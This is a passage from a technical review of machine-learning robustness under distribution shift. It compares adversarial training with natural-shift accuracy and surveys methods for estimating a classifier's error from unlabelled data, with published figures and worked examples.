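Some shifts reduced adversarial accuracy far more than the average shift did. For CIFAR-10 and L∞ attacks, it fell by 30 points in fog, 32 points under contrast changes and 38 points on artistic renditions. Adversarial training can still improve accuracy on renditions that have not been attacked.

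For most of the dataset shifts, adversarial accuracy on standard data linearly predicted adversarial accuracy on shifted data, with an R² above 0.9. The linear fit was worse for renditions, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and contrast, and worse still when the weaker models were excluded. One training method, HAT, lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points.

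The line also connects only like with like. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark found no evident correlation between adversarial accuracy on standard data and plain accuracy on shifted data, and on ImageNet only a weak one. Three CIFAR-10 models from the benchmark illustrate this:

| Model | Plain accuracy, standard data | Plain accuracy, shifted data | Adversarial accuracy, standard data | Adversarial accuracy, shifted data |
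|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| BDM, WRN-70-16 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| PGD training, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |

CARD-Deck, which led a public ranking for accuracy under corruptions, is the most accurate of the three models on shifted data but has almost no resistance to attack. Sorting the models by standard accuracy gives the correct order for accuracy on shifted data without an attack, while sorting them by adversarial accuracy puts CARD-Deck last.

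One of the benchmark's more pessimistic conclusions, that higher adversarial accuracy brings diminishing returns under shift, depends on measuring loss in percentage points. Models with higher adversarial accuracy lose more points. The BDM model loses 26, while FBF, the weakest model in the published ranking, loses 18. But BDM keeps 63% of its adversarial accuracy and FBF keeps 58%, so BDM's relative loss is slightly smaller.

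The predicted ceilings come from extending each line to 100% adversarial accuracy on standard data, far beyond the 70.7% of the best CIFAR-10 model in the ranking. They also depend on the benchmark fitting its lines to raw percentages. On the scale that Miller and colleagues use, any rising line maps 100% to 100%, so there would be no ceiling. The ceilings are therefore better evidence that current methods improve slowly than that they cannot improve past a limit. On ImageNet, for example, ten more points of adversarial accuracy on standard data brought only about one more point in fog.

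### Gains on bird recordings and medical images

Two recent studies found that adversarial training helped networks handle input changes not designed as attacks. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that each focus on one bird, then tested them on continuous recordings from fixed microphones, with background noise and overlapping calls. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is 1 if, for every species, the network ranks all recordings that contain the species above all recordings that do not.

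Across seven test sets, the average score rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network design and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The biggest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, was on a set with a lot of background noise. The score hardly changed on a set where ordinary training already reached 0.68. The researchers report that gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.43 for two kinds of attack used in training. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.79 with only seven test sets, so this pattern could be chance.

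The improvement in the average score is better supported, but its cause is less clear. The method perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs, and the comparison removes both perturbations at once, so some of the gain may come from perturbing the weights. Heinrich and colleagues also chose the perturbation size, 0.1, by testing on labelled field recordings from an eighth site. Even after adversarial training, attacks of that size on the networks' outputs reduced performance by more than 99%. The networks therefore scored better on natural recordings without having useful adversarial accuracy at the perturbation size used in training.

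In the medical study, *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation for such gains on five sets of small medical images. They first looked for features like B in the example above, which predict the label but which a tiny perturbation can reverse. They altered each training image so that an ordinary network classified it as another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a doctor, the images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled. A new network trained only on these images still scored 59.24% on unaltered tissue slides with their true labels, where guessing would give 11%. It must have learned from the small changes, since nothing else in the images matched the new labels.

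Adversarial training discourages a network from using such features. The results, with each class counting equally, were as follows for two of the five sets:

| Images | Training | Unaltered test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
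| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

On corrupted images, relative robustness was positive for four of the five sets, all but the chest X-rays for pneumonia. But the corruptions were synthetic changes, such as noise, blur, compression and altered contrast, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test images from independent sources. They also did not train their ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap with a smaller loss of standard accuracy.

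### Fine-tuning and changes of style

Many developers now fine-tune a large pre-trained network by training it further on their own data. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked adversarial and natural accuracy during fine-tuning for 231 models and seven methods, none of which used adversarial training. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, natural accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for several methods. Adversarial accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. The researchers attribute the fall to the network learning fragile features as it fits the new data.

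To test natural shifts, the study fine-tuned models on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as photographs and sketches. Accuracy on the other styles rose early, then levelled off below standard accuracy. A developer who stopped training when adversarial accuracy peaked would therefore have lost standard accuracy, probably for no benefit on new styles. The evidence is indirect because the study measured adversarial accuracy on five datasets and accuracy under natural shift on a sixth, so the two curves come from different models.

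### When adversarial training makes a shift worse

Features that survive small perturbations can also fail under natural variation. For example, a network may recognise a water bird by the lake behind it, which is too large for a small perturbation to erase. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on such backgrounds.

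Their explanation starts with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. An L2 attack of size ε can change the output by at most ε times the L2 norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Suppose the object and the background predict the label about equally well. The attack can change the output by up to ε if the model puts a weight of 1 on the object alone, but only by ε√(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71ε, if it puts a weight of ½ on each. Adversarial training therefore favours using the background as well as the object, because the attacker has to spread a perturbation of fixed size over more features.

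For an L∞ attack, the limit is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This is ε in both cases, so the background gives no advantage. It does give one if the background feature has larger values. If they are ten times as large, a weight of 0.05 has the same effect as ½ did before, and the limit falls to 0.55ε.

Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on five image benchmarks, including ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds, especially those trained against L2 perturbations. They also found that a stronger link between background and label in the training data raised adversarial accuracy, as long as the link persisted in the test data. In that situation, higher adversarial accuracy can reflect greater reliance on a cue that will fail where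 the link is absent.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026) qualifies this conclusion. It analyses a linear classifier with two features. The reliable feature always matches the label, while the misleading one matches it in, say, 95% of training examples but only half of test examples. A feature's separability is the squared distance of a class average from the midpoint, in units of the feature's spread. If the misleading feature is more separable and strongly linked to the label, both L2 and L∞ perturbations lower accuracy on the test distribution. L∞ perturbations can raise accuracy if the link is only moderate or if the reliable feature is more separable.

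Experiments on artificial data, including some with standard adversarial training, matched the theory. But the theoretical maps give every feature the same spread, so more separable features also have larger values. The theory therefore cannot be used to determine which of these two properties matters, and Moayeri and colleagues had already identified size as important for L∞ attacks. The paper also notes that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer cannot yet use the result to predict how adversarial training will affect a particular sign reader.

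### Which natural changes resemble small perturbations

Distance in pixels poorly predicts which natural changes behave like small perturbations. A sculpture of a dog differs from a photograph of one in nearly every pixel, but adversarial training can still help a network recognise it. Reducing a picture's contrast preserves every outline, but in the experiment by Ford and colleagues it lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network far more than that of the ordinary one.

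Most of the results fit a different distinction, between changes that disrupt fine detail but leave large shapes intact and changes that do not. Small perturbations are in the first group, and noise, blur, compression and the slight differences between consecutive video frames have much the same effect. Of all the synthetic measures that Taori and colleagues tried, robustness to Lp attacks had the highest correlation with robustness across video frames. Renditions replace texture but keep shape, which would put them in the first group too. Background noise in bird recordings may also belong there, though the role of the weight perturbations makes that less certain.

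Adversarial accuracy does not predict accuracy under fog, low contrast, new backgrounds, new viewpoints or a different mix of labels. Fog and low contrast weaken large shapes, and a network that has learned to ignore fine detail has little else to use. New backgrounds and viewpoints leave an object's details intact but remove context that a network may have relied on. A different mix of labels need not change any individual picture. Accuracy under one kind of attack does not always predict accuracy under another, either. In *OODRobustBench*, accuracy under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 had almost no correlation with accuracy under attacks that bend the picture slightly.

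Standard accuracy predicts accuracy on a newly collected set of similar photographs, such as ImageNetV2, much better than adversarial accuracy does. Even when a natural change resembles a small perturbation, adversarial training may reduce accuracy overall, as it did for the ResNet-50s on video. Checking this requires testing the network with and without adversarial training on data from the new source.

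## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Testing a model on data from a new source normally requires labels, which people must add by hand. Unlabelled inputs are much easier to collect. For example, a fleet of cars could send back thousands of pictures of road signs on its first day in a new country. Several methods try to estimate the model's error on the new data using the unlabelled inputs, the model itself and, usually, labelled data from the original source.

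### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that estimating accuracy from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about how the data changed. For example, suppose an input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When x = 1, the label y is 1 with probability 0.8, and when x = 0, y is always 0. A model that predicts y = x is wrong only when x = 1 and y = 0, which happens 10% of the time.

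Now suppose the share of inputs with x = 1 rises to 75%. Under covariate shift, 20% of the inputs with x = 1 still have the label 0, so the error is 0.75 × 20% = 15%. Under label shift, each label keeps its old mix of inputs. In the old data, x = 1 for every input with label 1 and for one in six inputs with label 0. If q is the new share of inputs with label 1, then q + (1 − q)/6 = 0.75, so q = 0.7. The error is then (1 − q)/6 = 0.3/6 = 5%.

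The unlabelled data and the model's predictions and confidences are identical in both cases. Any estimator that uses only these and the old data must return the same number for both, so it is wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues show that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the assumptions fix the new p(y|x) completely. In the example, the probability of y = 1 given x = 1 is 0.8 under covariate shift and 0.93 under label shift. Anyone who knew the new p(y|x) could write down the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. Every estimator therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, even if its designers do not state one.

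### Estimates from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy on new data is the model's average confidence there. It is correct if the model is calibrated on the new data, but models are often overconfident after a shift. Difference of confidences corrects for the overconfidence already present on the old data:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

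This assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), proposed by Garg and colleagues, instead assumes that the share of examples above a fixed confidence threshold keeps matching the accuracy. It sets the threshold so that this share equals the accuracy on the old data, then uses the share of new examples above the threshold as the estimated accuracy on the new data.

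Suppose a model gets eight of ten old pictures right, and that it returns these confidences:

| Pictures | Confidences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.867 |
| New | 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.82, 0.74, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.780 |

Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 78% on the new pictures. Difference of confidences subtracts the 6.7 points of overconfidence measured on the old pictures, which gives 71.3%. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses a threshold of 0.75. Eight old pictures and five of the ten new ones are above it, so the ATC estimate is 50%.

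ATC's estimate is exact when the number of mistakes above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it, so ATC does not have to identify which predictions are wrong. The threshold makes these numbers equal on the old data, and the method assumes that they stay equal on the new data.

Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on a wide range of shifts. They first applied temperature scaling to all models, which divides a model's scores by a constant chosen to improve calibration on the old data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The ATC figures use entropy instead of the highest probability to measure how certain a prediction is.

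| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Product reviews (Amazon-WILDS) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Animals, subtypes absent from training | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but it was still off by 11 points in the last row, where the model had to do something like recognise dogs of breeds it had never seen.

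Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which ATC's estimate is provably correct. A linear classifier uses one reliable feature and one misleading feature, and the shift changes only how often the misleading feature agrees with the label. All the classifier's mistakes, and all the examples below ATC's threshold, are examples where the misleading feature disagrees with the label. If such examples become three times as common, the true error and ATC's estimate of it both triple. But if the reliable feature also covers a narrower range of values in the new data, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

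### Agreement between models

Fitting the line that Miller and colleagues found between standard and shifted accuracy takes labels from the new source. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) credits Baek and colleagues (2022) with a way around this. They measured how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels, and found that where the accuracy line exists, agreement follows a line with almost the same slope a and intercept b:

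Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b

An evaluator can therefore fit a and b to the agreement between many pairs of models, then use them to estimate each model's accuracy on the unlabelled data from its standard accuracy. For example, if a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, a model with 95% standard accuracy has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, and 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.2 = 1.116. Its estimated accuracy on the unlabelled data is Φ(1.116), or about 87%.

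The method also provides a check on its assumption that accuracies follow a line. When they don't, agreement usually doesn't either, so widely scattered agreement points are a warning not to use the estimate. For tissue slides from a new hospital, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line.

The 2024 study extends the method to foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then fine-tuned for particular tasks. Copies fine-tuned from the same foundation model may make the same mistakes on new data, in which case their agreement overstates their accuracy. The study tests three ways of making the copies differ. The figures are average errors as a percentage of the true score.

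| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10, corruptions | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights in the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% |

Random starting weights worked best in each case, though the study gives no theoretical explanation. It also found that language models built on different foundation models could be pooled, because they fell on the same line. With larger collections of models, the method's error on Reddit questions was 3.5%, compared with 19.1% for ATC. On ImageNetV2, ATC had the lower error, 3.0% against 8.4%. This comparison left out shifts with a weak agreement line, so it covers only the cases that suit the method. The method was also unreliable for foundation models used without fine-tuning.

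### Projection Norm

All the estimators so far use only the model's outputs. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposes one that uses the weights instead. The evaluator first has the model label the new pictures, mistakes included, and then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pre-trained network that the model started from on the new pictures with those labels. The evaluator also fine-tunes a second fresh copy on the same number of original training pictures with their true labels. The Projection Norm is the L2 distance between the two copies' weights, and a larger distance predicts a higher error.

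Yu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a linear model. The training inputs vary in 1,000 coordinates, while the new inputs also vary in 500 others. The true label depends on one coordinate from each group. The model gives the additional coordinates zero weight because they didn't vary in training, so its confidence stays the same however much they vary, even as its error rises. But a copy trained on the new inputs can reproduce the model's answers partly through the additional coordinates. This moves the copy's weights further from the original ones, so the distance between them reflects the shift.

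To convert a distance between weights into an error rate, an evaluator needs some shifted datasets with labels, such as corrupted pictures, and fits a straight line to their distances and errors. The table shows how well such lines fit, as R² averaged over several networks. The language task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10, corruptions | CIFAR-100, corruptions | Language task, new sources |
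|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.505 |
| ATC | 0.913 | 0.939 | 0.522 |
| Disagreement between two models | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.409 |
| Projection Norm | 0.935 | 0.972 | 0.603 |

On corrupted pictures, all of these methods track the true error fairly well. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, Projection Norm improved on the other methods mainly on the hardest pictures, where average confidence and ATC often underestimated the error. Projection Norm requires additional training and about 1,000 new pictures. With only 100 pictures, its R² on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.466. It also tends to overestimate the error when only the mix of labels changes, because the weights change even if the new mix is easier.

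### The same estimators on attacked pictures

Yu and colleagues then applied the estimators to adversarial examples. They attacked every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set and used the line fitted on corrupted pictures to convert each estimator's output to an error rate. The table gives the results for several limits on the L∞ size of the perturbation. Yu and colleagues do not state the unit of these limits, but it is presumably one step on the usual 256-level scale, which would make the largest limit the common 8/255.

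| Limit | True error | Average confidence | ATC | Disagreement | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.25 | 31.4% | 19.3% | 14.6% | 16.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 67.0% | 17.4% | 12.0% | 23.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 96.0% | −0.3% | 1.3% | 18.4% | 31.8% |
| 2 | 99.9% | −6.2% | −2.2% | −0.3% | 26.4% |
| 8 | 100.0% | −6.5% | −2.4% | not given | 28.1% |

Under strong attacks, the model gets every picture wrong but is more confident than it is on clean pictures, so the error estimates based on confidence are as low as they can go. Some estimates are negative because the line falls below zero when the model is more confident than it was on any of the corrupted sets.

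This happens because the attack keeps increasing the loss on the true label even after the prediction flips. With two labels, confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. Suppose the true label leads by 4 on a clean picture, for a confidence of 98%. A weak attack might put the wrong label ahead by 0.5, for a confidence of 62%, and a strong attack might put it ahead by 8, for a confidence of 99.97%. Average confidence therefore falls under the weak attack, as it does in fog, but rises above its clean level under the strong one. This matches the table, where the confidence-based error estimates first rise and then collapse.

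Disagreement follows a similar pattern, but later. This is probably because weak attacks fool only one network, while strong attacks push both to the same wrong label.

Projection Norm avoids this collapse, but it measures the error poorly. At the weakest attack, it was the least accurate estimator in the table, estimating an error of 7.2% when the true error was 31.4%. From a limit of 0.5 upwards, its estimates stayed between about 22% and 32%, while the true error rose from 67% to 100%. Its root-mean-square error across all the attacks was about 66 percentage points, compared with 89 to 95 for the others. An evaluator could use it as a warning of an attack, since the estimate is well above the 5.2% for clean pictures, but not to judge how much the attack has raised the error.

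Even the Projection Norm may not reliably warn of an attack. The attack was designed only to fool the classifier, and a more careful attacker might also try to keep the Projection Norm low. All these estimators also describe a whole batch of inputs, so altering one stop sign among ten thousand pictures will barely change any of the estimates.

### Newer estimators

In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) estimate accuracy from the raw scores that a network computes before softmax, rather than from a single confidence per picture. They argue that softmax discards useful information and that one confidence threshold ignores differences between classes. For example, a model may need 95% confidence to be reliable on one class but only 80% on another.

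ALSA places reference points, called anchors, in the space of possible scores. Each anchor has a position, a strength and a reach, which the method learns from labelled pictures from the old source. The strength is positive where the model tends to be right and negative where it tends to be wrong. For each new picture, the method adds up the influence of all the anchors, which fades with distance, and converts the total into a probability that the prediction is correct. If no anchor has much influence on a picture, the method treats the prediction as a guess. The average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy.

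The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points. ALSA's results are for its main version. COT is a competing method that compares the distribution of predictions on the new data with the distribution of labels in the old data.

| New data | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
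| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office objects, other kinds of picture | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

ALSA is the safest choice here for someone who knows nothing about the shift, because its error stayed below 10 points on every dataset, while every other method exceeded 10 points at least once. However, the older ATC is more accurate on both sets of corruptions and on ImageNetV2.

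Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, add information about how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the classes, which they call dispersity. After a shift, a model may confidently assign most pictures to a few classes. Average confidence misses this failure, but the nuclear norm picks it up. To compute it, the evaluator puts the predicted probabilities in a matrix with one row per picture and one column per class, adds up the matrix's singular values, and divides by the largest total possible. For four pictures and two classes, the results look like this:

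| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, two pictures in each class | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four in one class | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Undecided on every picture | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Deng and colleagues compared 12 such measures on corruptions and natural shifts. Averaged over all their setups, R² between the measure and true accuracy was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for average confidence. The nuclear norm's advantage was largest for a ConvNeXt network on corrupted ImageNet pictures, where its R² was 0.967 and ATC's was 0.409. R² measures how well a line fits, and estimating an error rate still requires labelled shifted data to fit that line. The nuclear norm also became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many pictures as the most common one, because a correct but uneven mix of predictions then looks like a failure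 to predict some classes.

The nuclear norm can also rank different models on the same unlabelled data. On tissue slides from a new hospital, where standard accuracy is a poor guide, its rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.11 for ATC. ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs that two ResNet-50s misclassified, was harder for measures that use only dispersity. One of them had a rank correlation of −0.55, so it tended to rank worse models higher. The nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 on the same dataset.

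The test sets that Liu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues describe contain no attacked pictures, and there is reason to expect both methods to fail on such pictures. Swapping two columns of the matrix does not change its nuclear norm. In the first row of the example, an attacker could make every answer wrong by swapping the two classes, and the score would still be a perfect 1.00. An attack that pushed every picture towards one class would lower the score, but an attacker can avoid that. ALSA learns its anchors from unattacked pictures, where a very high score for one class usually means that the model is right. A strong attack produces equally high scores for a wrong class.

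### Using adversarial perturbations to estimate ordinary error

In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) use adversarial perturbations to estimate a model's error on unperturbed inputs. Researchers reuse popular test sets for years, so they may choose models that do well on those particular images but less well on new ones. Detecting this normally requires a new test set from the same source, which may not exist. Werpachowski and colleagues instead build a second error estimate from the old test set and check whether it matches the usual one.

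They attack each correctly classified picture by shifting it a few pixels in whichever direction produces the most confident mistake, and leave misclassified pictures alone. This produces far too many errors, so each one receives a weight:

weight of a misclassified picture = 1 / (1 + number of neighbouring pictures that the attack turns into it)

Suppose four equally likely pictures are small shifts of one another, and the model gets only one of them wrong. Its true error on them is 25%. The attack turns the other three into the misclassified one, so all four count as errors, but each has a weight of 1/4. The weighted error is therefore also 25%. The weighted estimate is unbiased as long as the model does not depend on the test set, and it varies less from sample to sample than the usual estimate. If the model has been tuned to the test pictures, the two estimates should differ, because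 the attack changes those pictures into ones that the tuning did not cover.

The statistical test detected, with 99.9994% confidence, that the VGG16 network depended on ImageNet's 1.27 million training pictures. It found no sign of dependence on the test pictures (p = 0.96). This is weak evidence that the test set is still sound, because the method also failed to detect overfitting on samples of training pictures about as large as the test set.

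The weights are correct only if the shifted pictures keep their labels and are as likely to occur as the originals. This assumption is reasonable for ImageNet photographs, which are not carefully centred, but Werpachowski and colleagues exclude MNIST and CIFAR-10 because those pictures are carefully centred. Calculating the weights also requires listing every picture that the attack could turn into a given one, which is easy for shifts of up to five pixels but not for ordinary pixel perturbations. The method needs labels, and it does not estimate error on data from a new source.

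Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, estimate a model's error under distribution shift without labels for the new pictures or access to the old ones. They first adapt a copy of the model to the new pictures. This copy should be more accurate on them, so how often it disagrees with the original model is a rough estimate of the original's error. But disagreement misses the mistakes that both models make. Lee and colleagues therefore perturb each picture before giving it to the adapted model, using the change within an L2 ball that most alters that model's output. The estimated error is the share of pictures for which the adapted model's prediction on the perturbed picture differs from the original model's prediction on the unperturbed one.

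A larger perturbation flips more answers and raises the estimate, so the size ε needs careful tuning. In the improved version, each picture has its own:

ε = ε₀ × log(number of classes) × (colour spread of new data / colour spread of old data) × (uncertainty + divergence)

Here ε₀ is a constant, usually 1. The uncertainty measures how much the adapted model's answer varies when the evaluator randomly switches off parts of the network, and the divergence measures how much its probabilities differ from the original model's. Pictures with low uncertainty and low divergence therefore get only a small perturbation. The formula is based on trial and error rather than a theorem.

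The table gives the average estimation errors in percentage points. The comparison method, RM, performed best on average among the older methods. It needs the labelled training data.

| New data | RM | Fixed ε | ε set for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from other collections | 11.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Office objects | 2.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Household objects in other styles | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
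| Photographs, after training on rendered objects | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 1.9 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Average over all 63 shifts | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

The last row shows a tie with RM, although Lee and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms existing ones. The method's main advantage is that it works without the old data, which a company may be unable to share. Setting ε for each picture usually helped, though not on CIFAR-10. Leaving out model adaptation raised the average error on the digits and office objects by 3.0, apparently in percentage points.

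This method uses perturbations to find pictures near the adapted model's decision boundary, where ordinary mistakes are common. The perturbation size ε is a tuning constant, not a limit on an attacker, and the estimate is not a bound on adversarial error. The method should work when mistakes on the new data lie near the boundary. But a strong attack moves pictures far past the boundary, and an adapted copy that starts from the attacked model may well give the same confident wrong answers. Small perturbations would then change few of those answers, and the estimated error would probably be far too low.

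## Error bounds and abstention from classifiers that disagree

An error estimate from unlabelled data can be accurate on average over many shifts but far too low for the one a developer faces. A developer who needs a safe upper limit can instead look for how wrong the model could be, given the old data. One way is to train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on the old data and disagree with it on as much of the new data as possible. Where the two differ, the old data give little reason to prefer the model, so it may be wrong there. If a thorough search for such a critic finds little disagreement, the model's error is probably low.

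### A bound from one critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, turn this idea into a bound on shifted error. Let f be the model, c a critic and t the true labelling, a function that gives every input its correct label in both the old and the new data. The disagreement discrepancy is how much more often two classifiers disagree on the new distribution Q than on the source distribution P:

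Δ(f, c) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ c(x) ], with x from Q, − Pr[ f(x) ≠ c(x) ], with x from P

A model's error is its disagreement with the true labelling, so R(Q) = R(P) + Δ(f, t) exactly. Nobody can compute Δ(f, t) without labels for the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore substitute the critic that their search finds, and assume that Δ(f, t) ≤ Δ(f, c). In other words, the true labelling must have no larger a discrepancy with the model than the critic has. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

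R(Q) ≤ (error on source test set) + (measured Δ(f, c)) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and new inputs used for the measurement. The last term corrects for finite samples and comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The factor of 4 arises because each source picture affects both the measured error and the measured disagreement, so it can move the total twice as far as a new picture can.

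In an example with invented numbers, a sign classifier mislabels 4% of 10,000 source pictures. The search returns a critic that disagrees with the classifier on 3% of those pictures and on 21% of 5,000 pictures from a new country.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Source error | 4.0% |
| Disagreement discrepancy, 21% − 3% | 18.0% |
| Sampling correction, δ = 0.01 | 3.7% |
| Bound on shifted error | 25.7% |

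If the reader's true error in the new country is 12%, Δ(f, t) is 8 points, the assumption holds, and the bound is correct but more than twice the true error. If the true error is 30%, Δ(f, t) is 26 points, the critic has missed much of the possible disagreement, and the bound is wrong. It may be impossible to detect this from the unlabelled pictures.

The "almost" in the title refers to the assumption. Some assumption is unavoidable, since unlabelled data alone cannot determine accuracy, but this one comes close to assuming the conclusion. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that it is equivalent to the bound, apart from the sampling terms. They defend it by arguing that the search picks the critic to contradict the model, whereas nobody chose the true labelling to do so. A true labelling that contradicted the model as much as possible would leave it with 0% accuracy on the new data, which hardly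 ever happens by accident.

The assumption also depends on how much freedom the critic has. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics that take either the model's internal features or its raw scores as input. Features give the critic more ways to disagree, so they produce a higher and safer bound. The table compares both versions with two of the estimators from the previous section, on 11 image datasets with δ = 0.01. "Held" is the share of shifts where the true error was at most the estimate, and "gap" is the average distance between the two in percentage points.

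| Method | Held, most training methods | Gap | Held, domain-adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 | 1.7% | 10.8 |
| ATC | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Bound, critic on features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Bound, critic on scores | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Same, without sampling correction | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |

For most training methods, the bound with a critic on scores failed at about the rate δ allows. ATC's estimates were less than half as far from the true error on average, but they were too low in 70% of cases. The bound is loose partly because some test sets were small, with as few as 68 new pictures. For a set that small, the correction for sample size alone is at least 18 points.

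Domain-adversarial training penalises a network if its features reveal whether a picture comes from the old or the new source. A critic with a large discrepancy would reveal the source. In the invented example, guessing "new" whenever the critic and the reader disagree would be right for 21% of new pictures and 97% of old ones, or 59% on average. Training that makes such guesses harder also removes the disagreement that the search is meant to find, whether or not the model's answers are right. Rosenfeld and Garg expected the bound to be less reliable for models trained this way, and it was, even though no attacker was involved.

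### Why the search can miss the largest disagreement

The bound is only as good as the search for a critic. Gradient methods cannot maximise a count of disagreements directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, or surrogate. Rosenfeld and Garg use cross-entropy to encourage agreement on the old data and the following loss to encourage disagreement on the new data:

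ln(1 + e^(s − m))

where s is the critic's score for the label that the model returned, and m is the average of its scores for all the other labels.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimising this surrogate can fail to maximise the discrepancy when there are more than two labels. Suppose there are ten labels, and one kind of picture makes up 0.6% of the old data and 1% of the new. Disagreeing with the model on these pictures would raise the discrepancy by 0.4 percentage points, so the best critic disagrees. But the surrogate is lowest when the critic gives the model's label a probability of 11.2% and each of the other nine labels 9.9%. The model's label is still the most probable, so the critic agrees with the model.

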